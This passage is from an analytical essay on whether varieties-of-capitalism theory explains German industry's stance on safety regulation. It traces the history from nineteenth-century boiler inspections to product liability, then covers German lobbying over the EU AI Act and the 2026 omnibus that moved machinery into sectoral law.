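The theory's prediction for the placement claim depends on the supplier. German manufacturers can often settle with a long-standing supplier who pays for a faulty part, so they should have little need for a law on that supplier's duties. The main suppliers of general-purpose models are outside German business networks, and many are American companies that offer standard terms. A model developer with customers all over the world would lose little if its reputation suffered in one German trade association. A German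 company should therefore want legal duties on the developer of the language model it buys, and care less about legal duties on the firm that has made its sensors for twenty years. A Japanese carmaker that buys an American model would be in a similar position.

### Why strictness is harder to predict

Suppose a standard allows a robot's camera to miss a person once in 10,000 approaches. Tightening the limit to once in a million could cost manufacturers a great deal, but the same committee would write the standard and the same engineers would apply it, so Hall and Soskice's reasoning does not predict which limit the German government would prefer.

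Hall and Soskice come closest to predicting how strict rules will be when they discuss deregulation. They expected companies in coordinated economies to support it less, because many of those companies' advantages depend on regulation, and they noted that it had gone much further in Britain and the United States than in northern Europe. But by deregulation they mainly meant removing limits on competition and giving markets a larger role, so a German company can defend industry-wide wage bargaining and still want less paperwork for its robots.

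Works councils could make a coordinated economy stricter about AI in factories. German employees elect these councils, which have considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions. Workers who share a factory floor with robots have more reason than managers to want expensive safety checks.

Incremental innovation could make rules that apply before sale either easier or harder for German firms to meet. Approval may be quick for a familiar machine with slightly better software, while a start-up with a new kind of machine has to prove everything from scratch. In that case, the rules would burden German firms less than their more radical competitors. But they would heavily burden a company that improves its software every month if each change required a new assessment. That company's attitude would depend on which changes the law counts as significant.

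Organised industry has not led to one level of strictness in consumer protection either. Gunnar Trumbull's *Consumer Capitalism* (2006) compares France and Germany, which both built up consumer protection from the 1970s. German policy treated consumers as economic actors who mainly needed good information, and relied heavily on standards that industry helped to write. French policy treated them more as citizens who needed protection from risky products, and placed more of the responsibility on producers. Germany had stronger industry associations, but France arguably had the more protective law. On AI, this pattern would lead France to favour binding duties for producers more than Germany does. France's support in 2023 for letting foundation model developers regulate themselves doesn't fit that prediction.

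### The state and change over time

That French position also points to a gap in the theory. Tonev (2024), in *From Models of Capitalism to Models of Regulation*, notes that the early literature focused on firms and partly or wholly ignored the state. Later scholars added a "state-permeated" type for economies in which the state holds economic as well as political control. Hall and Soskice do discuss the French state, whose elite schools and public service supply many large companies' managers. But they expect governments mainly to protect existing companies' advantages, which doesn't explain France's support for a newcomer like Mistral.

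Critics have also said that the theory explains why countries stay different better than it explains why they change. Hall and Soskice did consider change in 2001. They described how large German firms became sensitive to stoppages after moving some production abroad, and so stopped supporting lockouts. Employers' associations could then no longer resist high wage demands, and some smaller firms left the associations. Hall and Soskice expected negotiation to repair most such breakdowns, but conceded that a coordinated economy can deregulate more easily than a liberal one can learn to coordinate, because cooperation depends on shared expectations that take years to build.

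Hall and Thelen (2009) replied more fully in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*, arguing that institutions last only while the groups behind them find them worthwhile, and that companies regularly test how far they can bend the rules. This makes the theory less static, but also less predictive. If German companies turn against their own institutions when doing so benefits them, the theory can't firmly predict that they will defend standards committees in a dispute over AI.

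*Comparative institutional advantage* (2018), subtitled "an obituary", is harsher. It concludes that many arguments for the idea that institutions give each country an edge in certain products now seem outdated, and that the idea was forgotten soon after its early success. The form claim can still hold without that idea, because it requires only the more modest point that companies and governments protect arrangements they have already invested in.

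### Attempts to apply the theory to AI

Few scholars have applied this theory to AI rules. Tonev compared legal texts and policy documents from the United States and China, mainly on generative AI. China adopted binding national rules earlier, on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023, while the American government relied on voluntary commitments from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Tonev connected this difference to liberal capitalism in the United States and state-permeated capitalism in China.

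The connection is plausible, but we can't tell which difference matters by comparing two countries that differ in so many ways. China's rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", so control of political speech may explain them better than the organisation of Chinese companies does. American policy has also changed while American capitalism has stayed much the same. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which features in Tonev's comparison.

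Kumar et al. compared more places, coding 24 AI policy documents from 2018 to 2025 on four dimensions: who bears social risks, who has regulatory authority, how far policy takes labour into account, and how it builds ethics into institutions. They turned the codes into simple indices and found five models. The EU's model is rights-based, the US's is market-driven, China's is state-centric and India's is developmental, while Australia, Japan and Singapore share a hybrid model.

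These groups mix Hall and Soskice's types, since Australia is one of their six liberal economies and Japan is coordinated. Treating the EU as one unit also groups coordinated Germany with liberal Ireland. Kumar et al. attribute the differences to political and economic institutions, but coding policy documents can only show how the policies differ. Showing that institutions caused the differences would require measuring the institutions separately.

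Chauhan and Perera (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that research on AI rules should examine how the preferences of workers and firms combine and how national institutions constrain them. They add that AI, unlike earlier automation, affects well-paid workers in non-routine jobs. This could matter in Germany, where the engineering union is powerful and AI may affect design engineers as much as assembly workers. Their argument could support either stricter rules to protect those jobs or looser ones to keep employers competitive.

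Comparing Norway and Italy with Germany would be more useful than comparing the United States with China. Norway is a coordinated economy that depends heavily on oil and gas, while Italy has many machine builders but fits neither of Hall and Soskice's types well. If coordination shapes a country's stance on AI, Norway should want much the same rules as Germany, but if the mix of industries matters more, Italy's stance should be closer to Germany's.

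## How did German industry come to accept strict product-safety rules?

German product-safety law developed from private boiler inspections in the 1860s to strict liability in 1990. If the strictness claim is right, manufacturers should have been among those asking for these rules. If the form claim is right, they should have welcomed some rules and resisted others, depending on who wrote the details.

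### The boiler owners' inspectors

A steam boiler burst at a Mannheim brewery in January 1865, killing one man and injuring four others. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* attributes the explosion to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. A year later, about twenty boiler owners in the region founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. They modelled it on England's Manchester Steam Users' Association, which TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine* describes as the world's first technical inspection association.

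The society's engineer, Isambert, advised owners as well as inspecting their boilers. According to Meile der Innovationen, he found far fewer faults on his second tour and reported that some owners waited for him "like a sick person awaits a doctor". Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded a similar association in 1869. Textile manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen, now part of Wuppertal, did the same in 1872, according to TÜV Rheinland.

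Much of this history comes from companies that descend from the associations, so it may flatter the founders. Boilers also kept exploding, and DW's *150 years of keeping Germans safe* mentions a deadly explosion at Eschweiler, near Aachen, in 1881. Owners had another motive besides safety. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, the Mannheim society's success led the state to stop inspecting boilers, so owners could replace government officials with engineers they employed themselves.

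The associations later became the TÜV companies (*Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association), and the state gave them public tasks. The best known is regular car inspection, which became compulsory in 1951.

The founders were brewers, shipowners and mill owners, who used boilers but did not build them. A faulty boiler could destroy its owner's factory. Machine builders, who had less to lose because accidents happened on their customers' premises, took much longer to accept legal duties.

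### The 1968 law on machines

Until 1968, German law required employers to provide safe factory machines, but a company that designed a saw without a guard was free to sell it. According to Brüggemeier, Falke and Joerges (1991), in *Product Safety Legislation in the Federal Republic of Germany*, a 1929 bill would have let the authorities set safety requirements for the machines themselves, but it did not become law.

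The government presented a new bill in October 1966, and speakers in the Bundestag debate gave several explanations for the delay (Deutscher Bundestag, *66. Sitzung*, 1966). Stephan, speaking for the Social Democrats, said that influential interest groups had defeated the earlier attempts. Müller, a Christian Democrat, said the argument had been about whether the state should steer machine design through fixed legal norms, and whether that would hold back technology.

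By 1966 resistance to the law had weakened a lot. Stephan thought its opponents were now a small minority and that most machine makers were already trying to build safer products. He belonged to the parliamentary opposition and had just criticised industry, so he had little reason to flatter it.

One reason for the change was outside pressure. The International Labour Organization, in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, had adopted a convention on guarding machinery in 1963. The bill also differed from the one of 1929 in requiring machines to follow the "generally recognised rules of the art" and leaving experts rather than officials to decide what those were. Industry's standards committees had offered to do more work on safety, and the labour minister, Hans Katzer, thanked them for it.

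Katzer argued that a small company could no longer judge whether a complicated machine was safe, so the maker should share the responsibility. A forklift maker could make the same argument today about the AI model it buys. In 1966, though, the machine builders were the suppliers, and the law moved a duty from their customers to them. Katzer also said that most producers followed safety rules conscientiously, but a few outsiders used clever advertising to sell badly protected equipment. An established manufacturer could welcome a law against such competitors, for the reasons Stigler gave.

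The law required little of established manufacturers. Katzer told parliament that it would not cost the state or business a penny. The upper house wanted German rules to cover exported machines as well, but the government refused, and the Free Democrats thanked it for letting exporters follow the destination country's rules.

The Social Democrats also wanted the labour minister to be able to require approval or registration of especially dangerous machines before sale. According to the Bundestag's record of its February 1968 sitting, the labour committee's majority rejected this and asked the government to report later on whether such machines needed stronger measures. The committee dismissed fears that the law would create trade barriers and expected it to advertise German equipment.

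### How the law used engineers' standards

Brüggemeier and colleagues distinguish several formulas that German safety laws use to set how much protection a maker owes. The "generally recognised rules of the art" are what most practitioners regard as tried and tested. The "state of the art" is what is technically necessary and possible, even if it is not yet commercial practice. The "state of science and technology" can require a precaution that nobody can yet build, in which case the authority must refuse permission. The 1968 law used the first and least demanding formula.

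The labour ministry checked safety standards and put those it accepted on an official list. If a machine followed a listed standard, the authorities presumed that it met the law, unless they found a specific danger. A manufacturer could choose another design if it was at least as safe.

Enforcement was light. In 1984 inspectors tested 46,566 items and found defects in 24 percent of them, but issued only 49 sales bans, down from a peak of 377 in 1975, partly because many defects were minor and easy to fix. Manufacturers were launching about 180,000 new types of equipment a year, so inspectors never saw most products. More than half of the inspections took place at trade fairs, where officials could see only obvious defects. In a 1979 study, 47 percent of the officials saw themselves more as advisers and only 16 percent more as supervisors.

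Industry associations also tried to use standards as a defence against criticism. In its guidelines for industry's experts at Stiftung Warentest, the consumer testing foundation, the Federation of German Industries wrote that the foundation should not grade a feature below "satisfactory" if it matched the state of the art. The foundation preferred to set its own tests and believed better design could prevent many accidents that others blamed on users. An insurers' study, by contrast, attributed 99 percent of home and leisure accidents to people's mistakes.

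### From a German contract to a European method

The 1968 law depended heavily on a private organisation, the German Institute for Standardization (DIN). DIN began in 1917 as a committee of German industry and gained formal status as the national standards body only in June 1975, when it signed a contract with the federal government. DIN promised to consider the public interest, write standards that lawmakers could refer to, and let weaker groups take part. In return, the government recognised DIN as Germany's representative in international standards bodies and promised to use its standards in public purchasing.

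The contract also allows the government to ask for a standard and agree a deadline with DIN. While DIN works on it, the government generally does not write its own rule, but it can if the public interest requires it or the deadline passes. The government does not seem to have used this procedure, according to *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung* (2020), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service. The paper adds that the contract gave DIN no sovereign powers.

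KAN's *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) notes that DIN remained an association funded by industry, while other countries around this time nationalised their standards bodies or bound them by legislation. KAN, which represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, values the contract because it led to a block vote. Without consensus, a German committee may not decide against the unanimous vote of one group, such as the safety representatives. This limits what manufacturers can do, but a committee needs engineers who know the machines, and most of them work for manufacturers. The machine builders' association VDMA says openly in *Technical Regulations & Standardization* that it promotes its industry's competitiveness through DIN's mechanical engineering committee.

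European lawmakers later used a similar method. In the 1970s, member states tried to agree on detailed technical rules for one product after another, which was slow because every government had a veto. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach", under which EU directives state only the essential safety requirements and European standards bodies write the details. *The New Approach to technical harmonisation and standards* (Falke and Joerges, 2010) traces this approach partly to the EU's earlier directive on low-voltage electrical equipment. Brüggemeier and colleagues report that observers regarded the 1968 German law as a model for both the directive and the New Approach.

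The German government at first thought its own law already met the low-voltage directive's requirements. The European Commission disagreed and threatened to go to court, partly because the German law protected people but not property or domestic animals. Germany then amended its rules.

Germany did not accept every European safety law of this period. In 1992 it voted against a directive on general product safety, which allowed the Commission to order measures against dangerous consumer goods in all member states. It challenged that power in the European Court of Justice and lost in 1994. The directive was a horizontal rule with a central enforcer, so under the form claim we would expect some resistance, but Germany objected mainly to the Commission holding this power, not to how safe products had to be.

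### A metal press goes through the checks

Under this system, a company that builds a metal press for the EU market goes through a series of checks. A worker places each sheet of metal in the press by hand, so the main danger is that the press will close on the worker's fingers. The EU's Machinery Directive requires that people be unable to reach the press's parts while they are moving, but it does not specify how to prevent this.

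The manufacturer starts by listing the press's hazards and deciding how to reduce each one. It might install a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand interrupts them. The 2010 edition of the standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the tool as

S = K × T + C

Here K is the speed of an approaching hand, which the standard sets at 2,000 millimetres per second for short distances, and T is the time the press takes to stop. C allows for fingers that slip between the beams before the curtain reacts. For a curtain that reliably detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. If the press stops in 0.15 seconds, S is 300 + 128, or 428 millimetres. If it takes 0.20 seconds, S is 528 millimetres. Because this is more than 500 millimetres, the standard allows the manufacturer to recalculate with a hand speed of 1,600 millimetres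 per second, which reduces the distance to 500 millimetres, the minimum in that case.

The manufacturer records its risk assessment, drawings and test results in a technical file. It writes operating instructions, signs a declaration that the press meets EU law, and puts the CE mark on it. For most machines it can do all this without an outside body, but hand-fed presses are on the directive's list of especially dangerous machines. The manufacturer can still assess the press itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, it has to pay a notified body to examine the design or approve its quality system.

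Departing from a standard costs money. Companies with engineers on the committee can try to get their own way of stopping a press written into the standard.

Because of the list of dangerous machines, EU law also requires outside checks for some equipment, checks that the German parliament's committee had refused to provide for in 1968. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, divides the list in two (Kirsch, 2025). Manufacturers that follow the standards can still do their own assessment for machines in one part, but not for those in the other, which includes self-learning safety software.

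### Liability came from courts and Brussels

Chemie Grünenthal, a German drug company, launched the sedative Contergan in 1957. Its active ingredient, thalidomide, caused severe malformations in about 5,000 babies in West Germany whose mothers took it while pregnant, before the company withdrew the drug in November 1961. A criminal trial of company managers ran from 1968 to 1970 and ended without a verdict. Grünenthal agreed to pay the families 100 million marks. Under ordinary German law, families suing for compensation would have had to prove the company was at fault.

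In November 1968, while the trial was under way, the Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a farmer who had lost more than 4,000 chickens to fowl pest shortly after a vet inoculated them against it. The vaccine contained live virus. An expert thought bacteria had probably got into the vaccine when workers poured it into large bottles by hand, and might have reactivated the virus. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, and she could not know what had happened in its bottling room.

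In *Hühnerpest* (1968), the Bundesgerichtshof refused to introduce strict liability, saying that only the legislature could do so. Instead it shifted the burden of proving fault. The injured person still has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm, but the manufacturer then has to show that it was not at fault. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer organises production and can explain what went wrong, while the victim cannot. They left open whether the rule should apply to small businesses whose processes are easy to examine.

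A public institute had tested the batch of vaccine and released it before the company filled the bottles. The company's own expert called its methods "not unsatisfactory" and said that they met normal requirements. This did not persuade the court, because he had also suggested several affordable improvements that might have prevented the contamination. A manufacturer could therefore pass an official inspection, follow normal practice and still lose in court. The rule still applied in 2023, when the same court confirmed its established approach to proof in a dispute over a broken hip implant, which the manufacturer won, according to Lenz and Bertram's *Product liability*.

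Parliament introduced strict liability for medicines in 1976, after the Contergan disaster. The law covered even side effects that nobody could have foreseen when the company sold the drug, but it capped total compensation and required companies to have insurance or equivalent cover.

For other products, the change came from the EU. The European Commission proposed strict liability in 1976, including for defects that no one could have discovered at the time of sale. The governments took nine years to agree, and the resulting Product Liability Directive of 1985 added a development-risk defence, which frees the manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. Each country could remove this defence and could cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect.

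Germany passed its product-liability law in December 1989, more than a year after the European directive's deadline. It kept the development-risk defence and chose a liability cap of 160 million marks, later €85 million. Both choices favoured manufacturers, and few other member states adopted a cap. This is only indirect evidence of what industry wanted, because Germany's existing strict-liability laws already mostly set ceilings, as the judges in the fowl-pest case had noted.

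The 1989 law changed less than its name suggests, because manufacturers already had to prove that they were not at fault, and few could do so for a production error. The main difference was that careful manufacturers now had to pay as well. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice applied the law to a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. It held that the development-risk defence covers dangers not yet known to science, but not a known type of flaw that slips through inspection. The law covers damage to private property but not to business property, so the chicken farmer would still have had to rely on the 1968 ruling.

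### Why inspection was easier to accept

German industry's support for safety rules is clearest in inspection, where boiler owners set up the system themselves. Interest groups resisted machine-safety law for decades, and industry helped to shape it once it was clear that engineers would write the details. Injured people, judges and the Commission pushed for the liability rules.

One reason for the difference is that a company can budget for an inspection. The cost of liability is harder to predict because it depends on whether an accident happens and whether a judge agrees with the industry about what counts as careful work. Insurance reduces this uncertainty, but insurers need some idea of the largest possible claim. That helps explain why German strict liability laws so often include caps, and why manufacturers might accept strict liability more easily with a cap than without one.

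Industry's preference for inspection had limits. Boiler owners welcomed inspectors who worked for their own association, and machine builders accepted a law that relied on standards and occasional checks by officials. Industry was less willing to accept compulsory approval before sale, and even the Social Democrats thought requiring it for every machine would take too much bureaucracy.

Liability may also have made standards more useful to manufacturers. After 1968, a company facing a lawsuit needed records of how it had designed and tested its product, and engineers who followed a standard produced many of those records anyway. Following a standard gave the manufacturer a better basis for its defence than its own word, though it did not guarantee success in court.

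This history gives the strictness claim little support. German manufacturers accepted a high standard of safety, but mostly after accidents, outside pressure or court rulings, and their influence was usually on how the rules worked. The history fits the form claim better, and it is consistent with Trumbull's finding that German consumer policy relied on standards that industry helped to write. Complaints continued after industry accepted the rules. In *Technik-Kontrolle und Wirtschaft* (1981), Haier listed industry's own standards as a form of self-control and pointed out that German companies competed worldwide with companies from countries with far lighter controls.

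## What has German industry asked for in the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act follows the method that EU product law has used since 1985, in which the law sets goals and harmonised standards supply the engineering details. German industry has defended this method for decades. Its main complaint about the Act is that machine builders would have to apply the method to the same machine twice, under two laws. Some of its requests went further and would have removed duties altogether, which matters for judging whether it wants sectoral rules or just fewer rules.

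### Two lists of product laws

Under the Act, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component, or the product itself, and EU product law requires an outside check of that product. A self-learning camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes close is therefore high-risk, but software that predicts when a packaging machine's bearings will wear out is not.

High-risk AI has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Suppose a forklift has AI that brakes for pedestrians. Its maker has to look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life (Article 9) and check that the training images represent the people and warehouses the forklift will encounter (Article 10). The maker also has to write a technical file (Article 11), build in automatic logs (Article 12), and tell buyers how accurate the system is and where it fails (Article 13). A person must be able to monitor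 the system and override it (Article 14). The system has to be accurate enough for its purpose and withstand faults and cyberattacks (Article 15).

Annex I to the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections. In the 2024 version, Section A contained twelve, including the laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Articles 9 to 15 were to apply directly to high-risk AI in those products. Section B contained eight, including the laws on cars, tractors, aircraft and railways. The EU has to take Articles 9 to 15 into account when it next writes detailed rules for these sectors, but manufacturers do not have to follow the articles themselves.

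The Section A laws use the 1985 method, with the CE mark, while in most Section B sectors a public authority approves the product. Cars fall under Section B, so German carmakers already had the arrangement that machine builders later campaigned for.

### Requests from 2023 to 2026

The German government's best-known request during the original negotiations concerned model developers. In their joint paper of November 2023, Germany, France and Italy argued that AI's risks lie in its applications, not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The final Act gave the developers binding duties instead. The three governments' argument did not help manufacturers, because it implied that the duties should fall on applications, which include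 products such as a forklift with AI in it.

In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, signed an open letter requesting a two-year pause on the Act's duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Siemens and SAP did not sign, and Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, said a pause did not go far enough.

Late standards explain much of this pressure. Bitkom, a German digital industry association, asked in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* for 24 more months and for standards that draw on existing industry practice wherever possible. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI applications for *European AI Standards*, and concluded that companies needed at least twelve months to implement the standards but would have about six. Without finished standards, a manufacturer would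 have to work out for itself how accurate a pedestrian detector needs to be, and it would lose the presumption of compliance that comes from following them.

In a joint position of September 2025, BDI and MEDEF (2025), the main German and French business federations, called for clear and binding framework conditions. But they said the ultimate barrier was people's ability to integrate AI into their companies. An exemption from the Act would do little to improve that ability.

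The German government set out its own position in a paper of 23 October 2025, and on 18 November it joined France in asking for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The next day, the Commission proposed a regulation to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI (AI Omnibus). The proposal included a delay but left machinery in Section A.

During the negotiations, the machine builders' association VDMA then published a position paper asking the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, to move machinery to Section B. If they could not agree on a substantial simplification, VDMA recommended keeping the Act as it was, because a halfway solution could create even more confusion. An association that only wanted lighter duties would probably have preferred a partial exemption to none, so this gives some support to the form claim.

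Two other requests in the same paper would have had the opposite effect, giving machine builders a sectoral law with fewer AI duties. VDMA objected to adding new AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation and referred lawmakers to the safety requirements it already contained. It also wanted the definition of a safety component to exclude parts that a product needs to work. An autonomous forklift can't drive without the AI that steers it around people, so on a generous reading that AI might have been exempt from the high-risk rules.

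Merz took up industry's case at the Hannover Messe on 19 April 2026, arguing that industrial AI needs more regulatory freedom than consumer AI, according to Rinke and Burger's *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. He also complained that Brussels had planned the rules years ago without foreseeing how widely companies would use AI, according to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*. The electrical industry's association, ZVEI, had called for more industry-friendly rules just before the fair. Siemens threatened to invest elsewhere, but the threat is hard to assess because a company can redirect new spending much faster than it can move factories and engineers.

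Talks between Parliament and the Council collapsed on 28 April. As Koever reported, the negotiators could not agree on how to treat high-risk AI in products that sectoral laws already cover. Before they met again on 6 May, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a letter demanding a radical simplification of digital rules (heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*). More than 50 European and national associations signed another letter organised by DIGITALEUROPE. The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 May, and the EU announced it on 7 May.

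The negotiators had a deadline, so Merz and the chief executives may not deserve all the credit for this result. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) points out that without a deal, the first high-risk rules would have taken effect in August, before the standards and guidelines were ready. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU published it on 24 July. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the machinery change as an amendment that negotiators received at short notice and long disagreed about.

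### What the deal changed

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure it adopts alone but Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's Articles 9 to 15, along with its articles on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the Act. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

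So machine builders got the sectoral law that VDMA wanted, but with the added AI requirements it had opposed. BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026) presents the result more favourably, saying that AI in machinery "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". That is misleading, because the Act never classified all AI in machinery as high-risk, and the Omnibus itself still uses the Act's test to decide which systems are.

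The negotiators also considered moving medical devices and toys, but left both in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the decision ignored a Commission proposal from December to fix the overlap for medical devices. Merz had asked to exempt industrial AI "where possible", but the result covers only one branch of it.

The remaining Section A industries got some relief. The start date for high-risk AI in their products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify cases where a sectoral law already protects people at least as well as a particular duty in the Act, so that it can limit that duty. The new definition of a safety component clarifies that AI systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate a task do not qualify. A component whose failure would endanger people or property, such as a pedestrian detector,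 still qualifies.

### The €600,000 estimate

DIGITALEUROPE says in its press release on the deal that moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. If that were true, the savings would matter a great deal, because about 98 percent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, according to the EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*).

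The press release cites Kilian and colleagues for its figure. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of their study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a much lower one, with costs starting at about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies. DIGITALEUROPE does not explain the difference. Set-up costs could make the first year more expensive, and "up to" allows for a worst case that isn't typical.

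More importantly, the €200,000 is the cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements through harmonised standards, and only part of that work duplicates machinery law. The company would save €180,000 a year if the overlap were 90 percent, as the bank N26 claimed for its own industry, and €100,000 if it were 50 percent. Some of the remaining cost will also return in 2028, when the Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements take effect.

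The sample does not represent machine builders well either. The 23 organisations had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included defence, finance, publishing and legal technology firms. Kilian heads CertifAI, a company that tests AI, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. These interests differ, because testers earn money from strict rules and investors in start-ups usually prefer light ones.

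DIGITALEUROPE also said that manufacturers would no longer face a double conformity assessment. But the Act already required Section A manufacturers to include the AI requirements in the procedure set by their sectoral law, so they faced only one assessment, with more to check. VDMA made the more precise complaint that, under the AI Act, a manufacturer that assessed its own product by following harmonised standards could go on doing so only if it also followed standards covering the AI requirements, which did not yet exist. The Omnibus states that adding high-risk AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body.

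### Does machinery law already cover AI?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations". If they are right, the exemption lowers safety requirements, at least until 2028.

The machinery regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, includes rules written for AI. The EU adopted it partly because a 2020 Commission report had found gaps on AI and robotics in older product safety law. It requires an outside assessment of self-learning safety software, meaning components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The table compares the AI Act's requirements with the EU's safety requirements for such machines.

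| AI Act | Already in the Machinery Regulation | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Risk assessment that includes how the machine's behaviour may foreseeably evolve | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Training data (Art. 10) | The technical file for autonomous machines describes the data, where appropriate | Rules on the quality of the data and on checking it for bias |
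| Technical file (Art. 11) | Yes | Some AI-specific detail |
| Logs (Art. 12) | Data on safety decisions, kept for a year | Little |
| Information for users (Art. 13) | Instructions, and a machine that explains its planned actions to operators | A statement of how accurate the AI is |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | People can always correct the machine, which must stay within its set task and space | Measures against relying too much on the AI |
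| Accuracy, robustness, security (Art. 15) | Protection against faults, tampering and foreseeable attacks | A duty to measure and declare accuracy |

The unions' claim is therefore overstated on robustness, logs and human control. On logs, the Machinery Regulation is arguably stricter, because the AI Act requires manufacturers to keep logs for only six months. But manufacturers keep the machinery data only to prove compliance when an authority asks for it. Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to see a worker and leaves no record that would help a safety representative find out why. If the forklift's AI kept learning, there would be a record, but the representative would have no clear right to see it.

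The unions are right about training data and accuracy. Machinery law concentrates on whether the machine is safe, and the AI Act adds rules on how engineers build and test the AI. Suppose a camera system often misses workers in dark clothing because few appear in its training images. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to deal with the danger, and an outside assessor might find the fault. The AI Act would also have required the manufacturer to check the training data for such gaps, which could catch the problem much earlier.

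The phrase "self-evolving" may leave a wider gap. Many manufacturers train a vision system, freeze it and then sell it, so it does not learn in the factory. On a narrow reading of the regulation, such a system does not evolve, and the rules on recording its decisions and keeping it within its task would not apply. A camera that detects people would still be on the list of especially dangerous products, but in the part that lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their products without an outside body. The AI Act's requirements do not depend on whether the system keeps learning after sale.

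The new machinery requirements are due by 2 August 2028, and the AI Act's duties for medical devices and other Section A products will not apply before that date. The exemption therefore does not create a special two-year gap for machinery, contrary to what Ståhl and Romani suggest. The postponement delayed protection for users of all these products by a year. Machinery would fall behind only if the Commission missed its deadline, or if Parliament or the Council blocked the delegated act and nothing replaced it.

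After 2028, the level of protection depends on how the Commission interprets its instruction to "reflect" the Act's "relevant" requirements. It could copy Article 10 almost word for word or reduce it to a sentence about suitable data. Either way, companies seem likely to escape the Act's fines for breaking its high-risk rules, which can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, because the Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to each member state.

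### Opponents inside the industrial economy

The TÜV Association opposed the change. According to heise online's report on the chief executives' letter, the association argued that uniform rules for high-risk AI across product groups are the core of the Act, and that replacing them with sectoral rules would create a regulatory vacuum and then a patchwork. It also said Europe would lose the chance to set a global benchmark for trustworthy AI.

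Testing companies have an interest in strict rules, but even with the exemption, they keep their work on self-learning safety components because the Machinery Regulation also covers it. They may care more about having one set of AI rules, because a company that tests lifts, medical devices and machinery could then use the same methods and train its staff once. Their preference for a horizontal law is evidence against a simple version of the form claim, since they belong to the same industrial economy as the machine builders and have worked with sectoral standards for generations.

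The ETUC objected partly because the Act already let manufacturers avoid duplicate work. The Omnibus's preamble supports this argument. It says that the Act complements sectoral laws "without duplicating them" and lists three articles that let a manufacturer add AI checks to its existing risk and quality management. But it also says that applying the AI Act alongside the Machinery Regulation might lead to overlaps.

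The manufacturing unions had lower expectations of the Act. In 2025, their European federation, industriAll Europe, said that the Act had never been the right tool for dealing with AI's effects on workers' mental health, privacy and skills, and that simplifying it probably would not help much. The federation wanted a separate law on AI at work, especially on software that manages workers. This suggests that the unions did not defend the Act more strongly partly because it did little about the AI that worried many of their members.

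Koever reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned that the deal gives the Commission a back door to exempt more AI systems from the Act without new legislation. Under the final text, the Commission may restrict a duty only where the sectoral law offers equivalent protection, it may not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can object. But the Commission initially decides what counts as equivalent, and industry will presumably send it long lists of candidates for exemption.

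### What manufacturers wanted from AI suppliers

There is little sign that manufacturers used the Omnibus to demand more from AI suppliers, although the placement claim implies that they would have. VDMA's position paper and the statements on the deal from BDI and DIGITALEUROPE are about manufacturers' own duties. Linklaters notes that the Commission's proposal made no major changes to the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Manufacturers may have been satisfied with those duties, so their silence is weak evidence against the claim. The open letter of July 2025 is stronger evidence, because in it Airbus and Mercedes-Benz asked for a pause for model developers as well as for themselves.

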